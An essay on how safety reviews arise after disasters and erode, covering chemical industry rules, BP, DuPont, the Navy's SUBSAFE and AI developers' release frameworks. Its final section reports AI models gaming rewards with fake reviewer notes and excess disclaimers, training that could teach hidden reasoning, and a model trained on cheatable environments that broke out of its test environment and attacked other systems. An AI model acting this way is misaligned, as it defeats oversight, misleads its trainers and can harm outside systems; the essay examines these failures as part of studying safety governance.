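In December 1984 a storage tank at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal released a cloud of highly toxic gas over nearby housing. Hailwood and Gyenes, in *Safety Culture and Major Accidents*, put the immediate deaths at close to 2,000, and later estimates are much higher. The plant was unprofitable, and important safety equipment was missing or out of order. A company survey in 1982 had found major safety problems in the same unit. Union Carbide says it fixed them before the disaster, but even at the later trial it was unclear whether the Indian subsidiary or its American parent had been responsible for fixing them.

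The American industry first responded with voluntary measures. In 1985 the American Institute of Chemical Engineers set up the Center for Chemical Process Safety, which writes guidance for companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, adopted Responsible Care, a code on safety and pollution that all members had to accept. The industry needed a better reputation, because the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

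That same month, an explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers. Another killed 17 at an ARCO plant in nearby Channelview in July 1990. That November, Congress ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write rules on chemical accidents, and created the Chemical Safety Board to investigate them. An explosion in Sterlington, Louisiana, killed eight workers in 1991.

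OSHA's 1992 rule required hazard studies, management of change and pre-startup reviews at plants with large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals. EPA's 1996 rule was meant to protect people living nearby as well. It requires firms to work out how far their worst possible leak could spread and to file a plan for preventing accidents.

Bhopal killed many times more people than the American explosions did, but the United States made safety reviews binding only after the explosions. OSHA had been considering a rule since Bhopal, so the explosions may have sped it up rather than caused it. The rule also had gaps. In 1995, five workers died at a plant in Lodi, New Jersey, while mixing chemicals that were not on OSHA's list.

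### Whether Responsible Care worked

Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices, but each firm set its own targets and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox evaluated the programme using data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business.

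Firms with unusually dirty plants were more likely to be members. Members also reduced their emissions more slowly than other firms. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, but that method estimates the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left after 1990, and few did. King and Lenox did not find with either method that members improved faster. Members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

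A dirty firm might join because it expects trouble cleaning up and wants help, which would make the programme look worse than it is. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that made a firm more likely to join but should not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. For instance, strict local rules in New Jersey might push a firm to join without changing how it runs a plant in Louisiana.

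They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so the increase cancelled out more than three years of progress. The estimate would be too high if firms under pressure in New Jersey moved polluting work to Louisiana. It also depends on the data and method. An earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found increases of 7–9% in air pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the analysis.

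*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), however, found that membership reduced accidents. It studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated a reduction of 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, or 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants.

A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the firm's own equipment and stops its production, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Advice on preventing explosions is therefore useful to a firm even if nobody enforces it. OSHA's rule also applied for most of this period, and the code may have helped members comply with it.

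### Why a voluntary code can attract poor performers

Suppose joining a code on paper costs a firm $1 million and reduces its expected losses from lawsuits and protests by a tenth. A dirty firm that expects to lose $20 million saves $2 million, so it joins. A clean firm that expects to lose $5 million saves only $500,000, so it stays out. If outside auditors held every member to a standard that the dirty firm had to spend $5 million to meet, joining would no longer be a cheap way to look responsible.

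Any voluntary code, including an AI developer's safety framework, has this weakness if outsiders can't tell who is following it. King and Lenox found that large firms and firms with well-known names, as well as poor performers, were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. The large and well-known firms probably joined because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects American nuclear plants. The institute twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. In 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Responsible Care began requiring every member to get independent certification.

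### BP

OSHA's rule already required safety reviews at BP's Texas City refinery when an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180 on 23 March 2005. Operators restarting a unit had overfilled a tower, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent and exploded. Most of the dead were in or near office trailers that BP had put close to the unit.

The Chemical Safety Board found that BP's own procedures called for a pre-startup safety review, which would have included clearing unnecessary people from the area. The coordinator responsible didn't realise that it applied, so nobody did the review. Managers had decided that morning not to start the unit, because the tanks that would receive its output were full, but Hailwood and Gyenes report that nobody told the operators.

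BP then set up a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP wrongly took its low rate of personal injuries as evidence that its refineries were safe from explosions. Most personal injuries come from accidents such as slips and falls. The panel recommended an independent monitor who would report to the board for five years, and BP appointed one.

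In October 2009 OSHA proposed $87 million in fines against BP, mostly because it believed the company had not fixed hazards at Texas City as agreed after the explosion. BP disputed this but paid $50.6 million the next year. The monitor was still at work when OSHA made these findings, so having one wasn't enough to ensure that BP kept its promises.

On 20 April 2010 gas from an undersea well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, and killed 11 people. Managers had misread pressure data and let the crew replace heavy drilling fluid with seawater, which was too light to hold the gas back. The Baker panel had examined only BP's five US refineries. Like GM and Toyota, BP had concentrated its reforms on the part of its business that had caused the scandal.

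Crawley argues that a hazard study could have limited the damage in the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In 1984, a team studying the Clyde platform in the North Sea noticed that a surge of gas could blow out the liquid seal in a device that separates gas from drilling mud, so the designers made the seal deeper. The Deepwater Horizon had an off-the-shelf version of this device, and its seal blew out.

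### DuPont

DuPont started in 1802 as a gunpowder maker in Delaware. According to company histories, its 1811 safety rules kept workers out of a new or rebuilt mill until a senior manager had run it. This gave managers a strong personal reason to check the mill properly. DuPont seems to have adopted the rule before it had a major explosion of its own, though the industry already knew that powder mills could explode. The rule could do little about mills already in use, and an explosion in 1818 killed more than 30 people.

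DuPont later became so famous for safety that it sold advice to other companies. But in January 2010 its plant in Belle, West Virginia, had three leaks within 33 hours. In the last leak, a worn hose burst and sprayed a worker with phosgene, a poisonous gas once used as a weapon, killing him. Investigators blamed poor planning, poor communication between operators and overdue maintenance, according to Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*.

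The weakness that investigators found in 2010 had existed since at least 1988. The Chemical Safety Board also found that DuPont's staff had considered enclosing the phosgene equipment that year, at a cost of about $2 million, but decided against it, partly because they feared setting a precedent for other toxic chemicals.

In November 2014 a leak of another toxic chemical killed four workers at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. Liquid had often collected in the plant's vent pipes, and the plant had come to treat draining it by hand as a routine job rather than a sign that the design needed another review. Workers drained the pipes inside a building whose ventilation fans were not working on the night of the leak.

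### US rules and the Chemical Safety Board in 2026

OSHA has barely changed its 1992 rule, but EPA's has been tightened and loosened repeatedly. Congress exempted propane and other flammable fuels from it in 1999. After an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people in 2013, President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety, and EPA tightened its rule in January 2017. EPA repealed several major parts of that version in December 2019, tightened the rule again in 2024, and proposed loosening it again in February 2026, according to a listing from the Office of Management and Budget. The proposal is not yet final.

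EPA expects its latest proposal to save companies about $240 million a year. The proposal would remove requirements that duplicate OSHA's, which may be reasonable. It would also remove requirements that lack specific data showing they reduce accidents. Missing data on whether a safeguard works doesn't show that the danger has fallen, so that part of the proposal would be erosion. The Chemical Safety Board called the proposal "a significant step backwards".

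The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) may be shut down. It has fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million, and President Trump has proposed ending its funding. He proposed this several times before, and Congress refused each time. The board can only recommend changes, and companies can ignore its recommendations. Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026) reports that an Ohio resin maker has not answered the board's letters about a fatal explosion in 2021, even after pleading guilty to a federal crime over the explosion.

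The deadliest recent accident happened at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, where a chemical tank failed on 26 May 2026 and killed 11 workers. An inspection contractor had found the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months earlier, according to ABC13 Houston's *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026), but the warning did not prevent the deaths. Occupational Health & Safety's *Nippon Dynawave Details Probe into Fatal Longview Mill Incident* (2026) reports that investigators were still collecting evidence in November.

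In the table, DuPont's figure is an upper limit, because there is little public evidence about its reviews in the years between.

| Trigger | Gate or reform | First documented weakening or failure | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up problems at ICI's large new plants | Hazard study, 1964 | Unfinished studies and untrained leaders, 1980s | 16–25 |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Responsible Care, 1989 | No sign that members cut pollution faster, 2000 | About 11 |
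| Bhopal, then explosions in Texas, 1989–90 | OSHA's process safety rule, 1992 | Deaths involving unlisted chemicals, 1995 | 3 |
| Bhopal, then explosions in Texas, 1989–90 | EPA's risk management rule, 1996 | Exemption for flammable fuels, 1999 (arguably justified) | 3 |
| West, Texas, explosion, 2013 | Stricter EPA rule, 2017 | Partial repeal, 2019 | Almost 3 |
| Texas City, 2005 | BP's refinery reforms and monitor, 2007 | OSHA's findings of unfixed hazards, 2009 | 2 |
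| Known dangers of gunpowder | DuPont's rule that managers run new mills first, 1811 | Decision not to enclose phosgene at Belle, 1988 | At most 177 |

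## How often disaster came first, and what the lasting reviews had in common

The table groups the 25 gates and reforms in the histories of the four industries by trigger. "Own" means the organisation itself had a disaster, and "industry" means a law, guideline or joint body followed disasters elsewhere in the industry. Figures in brackets are years since the reform.

The last column lists the next similar accident in those histories, even if the gate didn't cover it. For the two airline systems, it lists a fatal crash that followed warnings nobody acted on. "None found" doesn't prove there was none.

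| Trigger | Gate or reform | First weakening or failure | Next comparable failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own: Apollo 1 | NASA's safety offices, 1967 | 1980 (13) | Challenger, 1986 (19) |
| Own: Tylenol poisonings | Tamper-resistant packaging, 1982 | 1986 (4) | Another poisoning, 1986 (4) |
| Own: Challenger | NASA's headquarters safety office, 1986 | 1991 (5) | Columbia, 2003 (17) |
| Own: Columbia | NASA's technical authority, 2005 | 2024 (19) | None found |
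| Own: Texas City | BP's refinery reforms, 2007 | 2009 (2) | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 (3) |
| Own: unintended acceleration | Toyota's longer development, 2010 | 2014 (4) | None found |
| Own: ignition switch | GM's recall and subsystem checks, 2014 | 2023 (9) | None found |
| Own: Tempe crash | Uber's safety management system, 2018 | None before the sale in 2020 | None found |
| Own: 737 MAX | Boeing's safety organisation, 2019 | 2024 (4) | None found |
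| Own: San Francisco crash | Cruise's new safety leadership, 2023–24 | None before GM ended the business in 2024 | None found |
| Industry: contaminated antitoxin | US licences for biological products, 1902 | 1955 (53) | Cutter polio vaccine, 1955 (53) |
| Industry: Elixir Sulfanilamide | FDA safety review, 1938 | By 1960 (22) | Thalidomide samples, by 1960 (22) |
| Industry: thalidomide abroad | Explicit FDA approval, 1962 | 1992 (30), arguably justified | Vioxx, on sale from 1999 (37) |
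| Industry: TWA 514 | Confidential incident reporting, 1976 | 2025 (49) | Reagan National, 2025 (49) |
| Industry: Bhopal | Responsible Care, 1989 | 2000 (11) | None found |
| Industry: Bhopal, Texas explosions | OSHA's process safety rule, 1992 | 1995 (3) | Texas City, 2005 (13) |
| Industry: Bhopal, Texas explosions | EPA's risk management rule, 1996 | 1999 (3), arguably justified | Texas City, 2005 (9) |
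| Industry: ValuJet, TWA 800 | CAST, about 1998 | 2025 (27) | Reagan National, 2025 (27) |
| Industry: Vioxx | FDA's powers after approval, 2007 | 2015 (8) | None found |
| Industry: TGN1412 | European guidance on first trials, 2007 | 2016 (9) | Rennes, 2016 (9) |
| Industry: West, Texas | Stricter EPA rule, 2017 | 2019 (almost 3) | Longview, 2026 (9) |
| Industry: 737 MAX | Aircraft certification law, 2020 | 2022 (2), arguably justified | None found |
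| None: known dangers of gunpowder | DuPont's rule for new mills, 1811 | By 1988 (at most 177) | Mill explosion, 1818 (7) |
| None: start-up problems | ICI's hazard study, 1964 | 1980s (16–25) | Fatal fire at ICI, 1965 (1) |
| None, or perhaps Uber's crash | Waymo's readiness review, 2020 | 2025 (5) | None found |

Of the 25 reviews, 22 (88%) followed a disaster. Ten followed a disaster at the organisation itself, if Cruise's crash counts as one, and 12 followed disasters elsewhere in the industry. None followed a near miss alone, although the 1962 drug law is fairly close to an exception. ICI's hazard study is the clearest case of a review adopted without a prior disaster.

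The 88% figure is not an estimate of how often disaster comes first, because the cases were selected rather than sampled and gates that follow a disaster are more likely to be documented.

Uber and Cruise left the business before any weakening of their gates became known. The other 23 gates took between 2 and 53 years to weaken or fail, except DuPont's, which took at most 177 years. The median was nine years, and ten of the 23 lasted five years or less.

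Gates that followed an organisation's own disaster lasted a median of between four and five years, compared with ten for the industry-wide reforms. So having its own disaster doesn't seem to make an organisation keep its review longer. The comparison is rough because most of the industry-wide reforms are laws or permanent bodies, which are harder to abandon than a company's own procedures.

Five gates clearly lasted more than 20 years: the three drug laws of 1902, 1938 and 1962, the reporting scheme for pilots, and CAST. Each gave a continuing job to an organisation outside the firm. That isn't enough by itself, since OSHA's rule, both EPA rules and the aircraft certification law also did this but weakened within about three years.

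### USS Thresher

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, offers better evidence about why reviews last. It is more than 60 years old, and outsiders have studied it while it was working rather than after a failure.

On 10 April 1963 USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarine, sank during a deep-dive test with 129 people on board, including 17 civilians. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's likely explanation. A pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, salt water caused short circuits that shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the air system that should have brought the submarine to the surface. Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, notes that some acoustic experts doubt the flooding, because recordings of the sinking didn't pick up a leak.

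Whatever the cause, the shipyard had had a warning. Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the suspect type. Inspectors tested 145 of them, on the understanding that the tests must not delay the ship, and found 14% substandard. At that rate, the submarine would have had more than 400 substandard joints, but the Navy sent it to sea anyway.

The Navy created SUBSAFE that June, less than two months after the sinking, and issued its requirements in December.

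### How SUBSAFE works

SUBSAFE covers only keeping water out of the hull and getting a flooded submarine back to the surface. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and the reactor. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that this narrow scope makes the extra rigour easier to accept. The scope also excludes some fatal accidents, such as the 1988 fire on USS Bonefish that killed three sailors.

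SUBSAFE requires documentary proof for every part within its scope. The records include test results and the signatures of the people who did the work, and the Navy keeps them for the life of the submarine. They can trace metal back to the mine it came from, according to *USS Thresher* (2023) from NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships. Without this proof, the Navy won't certify the work, however good it is. Estimates of probability don't count as proof, because usually nobody can verify them.

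Three separate offices must agree before a submarine goes to sea. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, but can choose only from designs that a technical authority has approved. A safety and quality office checks that both follow the rules. Sullivan testified that each office can stop the certification until somebody resolves the problem. The Qualified Person who certifies medicines in the EU can likewise block a release by withholding agreement.

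The Navy can also restrict a submarine without keeping it in port. After Thresher sank, the Navy limited how deep its other submarines could dive until they had passed the new checks. It can still let a submarine sail with a known defect, provided the submarine stays shallow or slow.

Auditors examine each new submarine before its sea trials. Every two years they also audit the organisations that do SUBSAFE work, including the Navy's own headquarters. A typical team has 20 to 30 people, about 80% of them from other sites in the programme. After a long overhaul, auditors pick at least three critical components and check the records to see who installed and inspected each one and whether those people had the right training.

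Everyone from apprentices to admirals also takes yearly training. They watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. If employees forget most accidents within three years, a yearly reminder is frequent enough to help.

### The safety record and USS Scorpion

By its own count, the Navy lost 16 submarines to accidents between 1915 and 1963, and it reports losing no SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. The only submarine it has lost since 1963 is USS Scorpion, which was not certified and sank in May 1968 with 99 men on board.

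Scorpion had no SUBSAFE certificate. The Navy was under Cold War pressure to shorten overhauls, so in 1967 the Chief of Naval Operations allowed Scorpion a reduced overhaul and deferred its SUBSAFE inspections. Nobody knows for certain why the submarine sank. Leveson thinks one of its own torpedoes most likely exploded, and Sullivan said SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss.

The Navy bypassed SUBSAFE certification for Scorpion within four years, sooner than the median in the table, so the loss of Scorpion is not evidence that certified submarines sink. SUBSAFE had added to the pressure to bypass certification, because its stricter standards had made parts such as seawater piping scarce.

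The Navy's figure of one loss every three years before 1963 also somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect. Cox lists only three submarines in service that sank between 1946 and 1963, or one every six years. At that rate, the Navy would have expected to lose ten in the next 60 years, and the chance of losing no more than one would be about 1 in 2,000. Submarines almost certainly became safer, but SUBSAFE may not be the only reason. Of those three submarines, one sank after battery explosions and another after a collision, and SUBSAFE addresses neither danger.

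An accident in 2005 provides more direct evidence. USS San Francisco hit an underwater mountain at high speed, killing one sailor. The pressure hull held, the emergency surfacing system worked, and the 26-year-old submarine returned to port under its own power.

### Complacency in the 1980s

In 1984 the Navy ordered an evaluation of the whole programme, and in September 1985 it set up the independent safety and quality office. The office's audits found discrepancies, and several SUBSAFE components broke down. Senior experts then reviewed the programme and found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had started to treat standards as goals instead of requirements.

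The Navy found the erosion and acted on it before another submarine sank. In 1986 it extended the audits, which had covered only individual submarines, to shipyards, offices and headquarters. The Challenger disaster that January made the review more urgent, but the Navy had begun it more than a year earlier.

SUBSAFE may have outlasted many other reviews because somebody had the job of finding where it had eroded, rather than because it resisted erosion. Reason (1997), a psychologist who studied accidents, wrote that conversions to safety after an accident are "all too often shortlived". He thought organisations could instead build a safety culture from everyday practices.

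The Navy still worries about forgetting past disasters. In *The US Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*, Duryea lists short memories, falling budgets, fraud and the lack of a recent defining disaster among the threats to the submarine safety programme. Fraud is especially dangerous for a review that relies on signed records.

### What NASA lacked

In August 2002 NASA began studying how the Navy kept its submarines safe. NASA and NAVSEA's *NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange* (2002) came out that December, six weeks before the Columbia disaster. It found several differences:

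| | Navy submarines | NASA's human spaceflight |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls technical requirements | An authority separate from the programme managers | Each programme manager, within general policy |
| Waivers | Rare on new submarines, and only with the agreement of the technical authority and safety office | Programmes had often needed to waive requirements |
| Role of the safety office | Independent checker | Adviser, technical helper and checker at once |
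| Tracing critical parts through their records | Routine before certification | Only when a specific problem arose |
| Training on past disasters | Yearly, including Thresher and Challenger | No formal course on Challenger |

The Navy was teaching its staff about Challenger when NASA had no such course. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that one Navy office had taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 people since 1996.

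The comparison doesn't prove that the Navy's methods would have saved Columbia. NASA's team watched some audits, but it also relied on what the Navy told it, and the Navy reviewed the report. The Columbia board later found that NASA's briefings on its own safety culture "did not reflect reality", so the Navy's description of itself also deserves some scepticism. But the most important gap between NASA and the Navy closely matches what went wrong in the accident, because the shuttle's managers could set and waive their own safety requirements.

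The timing also partly supports the view that reform needs a disaster. In December 2002 NASA's team thought a central technical authority might not be practical for the agency. Eight months later, after seven astronauts had died, the Columbia board recommended one, and NASA created it in 2005.

### A Navy review that began without an accident

Naval Reactors, the office that controls the Navy's nuclear propulsion, better supports the view that strict reviews can come before a disaster. Its safety programme dates from the Navy's first nuclear-powered warship, USS Nautilus, and SUBSAFE later borrowed some of its ideas. By 2003 the Navy had logged more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If the yearly risk per reactor were above about 1 in 1,800, a record this clean would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

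Naval Reactors trains its staff on other organisations' accidents, including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Its director serves for at least eight years, and it records the reason for every technical requirement. But it has no shareholders or customers to satisfy, so its example doesn't show that a company would be equally careful.

### Other explanations for SUBSAFE's success

The Navy doesn't lose customers to competitors when a submarine is late, but it did have a military rival in the Soviet Union. That rivalry helped lead to Scorpion's exemption from SUBSAFE, yet the program survived two more decades of the Cold War. A review can therefore survive the pressure of a race, at least when a delay to one submarine won't decide the outcome.

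The Navy's budget may matter more. Taxpayers pay for the submarines, and NASA and NAVSEA sum up the programme's position as "no certification, no submarine". In the early 1990s, orders fell from about five submarines a year to one every two years, and Electric Boat, one of the shipbuilders, struggled to survive. But it couldn't win orders by skipping SUBSAFE, because the Navy, its main customer, insisted on certification.

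Stable technology probably helped too. A submarine takes about five years to build, and each class reuses specifications from earlier ones, so the Navy can often prescribe both the result and how to achieve it. For new technology, it reviews each contractor's approach instead.

Familiar technology doesn't guarantee safety, though. Cox lists five Soviet or Russian nuclear submarines that sank in accidents between 1970 and 2000. Four had fires or explosions, which SUBSAFE doesn't cover, but the fifth, K-429, sank during a test dive in 1983.

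### What a company in a race could copy

A company can know about SUBSAFE and still ignore its lessons. In June 2023 OceanGate's Titan, a submersible that took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, imploded and killed five people. WHRO's *After its own submarine tragedy, the U.S. Navy adopted a safety program* reports that OceanGate had deliberately avoided hiring former Navy submarine officers. The company's founder, who died on board, had said that safety could stifle innovation.

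SUBSAFE's narrow scope would be the easiest part for a company to copy. The company could choose a few kinds of irreversible harm and demand strong evidence of safety only for those. It wouldn't have to foresee every accident, because analysing hazards can prevent "whole classes of potential accidents", as *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) argues. Yearly training on other firms' disasters would also cost little compared with delaying a product, as would audits that include senior managers.

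Partial restrictions would be especially useful in a race between developers, because a reviewer who can only approve or block a product will face enormous pressure to approve it. Instead of blocking it, the reviewer could limit who uses it or what it can do, much as the Navy can limit how deep a submarine dives.

A company could also separate its reviewers from the managers responsible for launch dates. But both would usually answer to the same chief executive, who could grant an exemption as the Chief of Naval Operations did for Scorpion. Exemptions would be harder to grant quietly if the company reported each one to someone outside it. The company would also need enough reviewers and testing capacity before the rules took effect, or delays in the review would become a reason to skip it.

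Documentary proof is harder to transfer to AI. An inspector can compare a weld with a known standard, but AI developers have no agreed specification that a safe model must meet. Proving which tests they ran is easier than proving that a model that passes them is safe.

The one feature a company can't create alone is a customer who refuses to buy anything uncertified. In the earlier example, a firm skipped a $50 million gate because it expected the gate to save it only $20 million. The firm would adopt the gate if skipping it meant losing $500 million in sales, even if it thought a disaster was impossible. A company with many customers and several competitors would face a similar loss only if a law, or an agreement among its largest customers, required certification.

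## AI developers' release rules before the 2026 incidents

By the end of 2025, twelve AI developers had published safety frameworks without an AI catastrophe to prompt them. Competing companies can therefore write release rules before a disaster, and some of those rules later took time and money to follow. But the first two companies to write frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI, both loosened theirs within 16 months.

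### What moved the developers

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they expected AI to become dangerous and wanted to develop it more cautiously. Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped the policy would make its staff treat safeguards as a condition of launch, encourage rivals to adopt similar rules, and produce evidence that would persuade governments to act.

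Anthropic's rivals followed with their own policies. OpenAI (2023) published its first Preparedness Framework that December, three months after Anthropic's policy. The framework's second version credits Anthropic for the idea of separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, and Meta for some of the criteria OpenAI uses to choose which dangers to track.

Governments probably did more to get the other developers to adopt frameworks. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary pledges from seven companies, including a promise to test models before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and the other nine developers published theirs after the summit.

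Employees have both weakened and sought checks on AI companies' leaders. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but reinstated him within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The directors had the formal power to remove him but could not keep him out when the staff opposed it. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees, mostly from OpenAI, publicly asked AI companies to let staff warn about dangers without retaliation. Anthropic now has an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its policy, and promises not to use employment agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. Such protections make it easier to object to a release but don't give anyone the power to stop it.

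### How an if-then rule works

In a safety framework, a developer promises that if tests show a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place before going further.

Anthropic's policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. These safeguards include filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model. If they weren't ready, Anthropic had to hold the model back.

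OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two risk levels, High and Critical. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical needs them even during development. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

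Both companies left the strictest parts of their rules unfinished. Anthropic hardly defined the levels above ASL-3. OpenAI's rule for a Critical model was to halt development until it had specified good enough safeguards. Waiting until engineers understand a danger better makes sense, but it means that a company writes its strictest rules when it has a valuable model waiting. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, after concluding that its Astra model might be Critical (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Astra became its first model with that rating in September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

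Developers can also struggle to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model could guide a novice through laboratory work. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time the results arrive.

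The effect of an if-then rule therefore depends heavily on who has to prove what. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe. Anthropic, by contrast, began requiring its staff in October 2024 to make the case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold.

### Who can stop a release

The table summarises the rules in OpenAI's 2025 framework and in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect that February.

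| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the evidence | A Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints for a year at a time | Internal experts, then separate internal reviewers |
| Who decides | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Role of the board | Its safety committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it | Usually learns of the decision afterwards |

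OpenAI's advisory group cannot stop a release. It makes recommendations, but leaders can reject them or decide without them. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", so a model can be released while the group is still deliberating. In the EU, by contrast, a batch of medicine stays off the market until the Qualified Person signs. OpenAI's board can stop a release, but it would have to overrule a chief executive whom the staff had already forced it to reinstate once.

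Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closer to having a veto, because the job includes approving decisions to develop or deploy models. But the policy has no rule for what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a decision in advance only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already create. The trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewer.

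In both companies, the person ultimately responsible for revenue and launch dates also decides whether a model is safe enough to release. NASA tried to separate those jobs after the Columbia accident, and the Navy did so for its submarines.

### Three decisions that cost something

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. The filters took work to build and can block legitimate questions, though Anthropic later described the burden on the company as reasonable. Anthropic therefore followed its own rule under uncertainty when the burden was manageable. Because it never had to postpone the launch indefinitely, the case doesn't show what it would have done if it could not build the safeguards in time.

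The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a larger sacrifice. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, many of them responsible for widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The restriction resembles the Navy's practice of letting a submarine sail but limiting how deep it can dive. Anthropic gave up sales, though it also gained publicity and close relationships with large customers.

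The policy didn't require the restriction, so a different chief executive could have released the model without breaking the rules. Anthropic had removed the policy's references to cyber operations that February, and had never listed them as a formal category before that. Managers used their own judgement, which reflects well on them but is weak evidence that the written policy works.

The third decision concerned reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for the results of its own attempts at tasks. Each task runs in a training environment, such as a simulated computer with a program to repair and an automatic test of the result. If the test is badly designed, the model can earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's staff were creating environments faster than they could check them. They had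 also found that some training runs were accidentally rewarding or penalising the model's written reasoning, which could teach it to hide what it was doing.

An earlier warning came in February 2026, when Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty.

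In April Anthropic froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the system, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before anyone could use it again. They flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Around the same time, the company moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

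Anthropic's freeze on changes to its training environments is the best evidence so far that a frontier developer can slow itself down without a disaster. Nobody had died, and no regulator had ordered the freeze. Anthropic acted on defects that its own monitoring had found. But the freeze did not stop training as a whole, and a company has commercial reasons to repair a messy system that produces unreliable models.

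A later experiment suggests that the defects mattered. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat, and in simulations the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other computer systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

Anthropic had reason to look careful when it published this account in August 2026, having just disclosed that its models had broken into real computers during outside tests. It also admitted that the spring work had paid too little attention to test environments, especially those run by other organisations, and that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms. GM, Toyota and BP had left similar gaps in their reforms.

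### How the rules loosened before 2026

Anthropic first revised its policy substantially in October 2024. It stopped committing to particular tests in advance and dropped a requirement for a fixed safety margin between a model and the next threshold. It also raised the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) admits that it had just missed the three-month deadline by three days, and argues that the short interval led to rushed tests. That is a plausible reason, and less frequent but better tests could be safer, though this isn't evidence that the danger had fallen.

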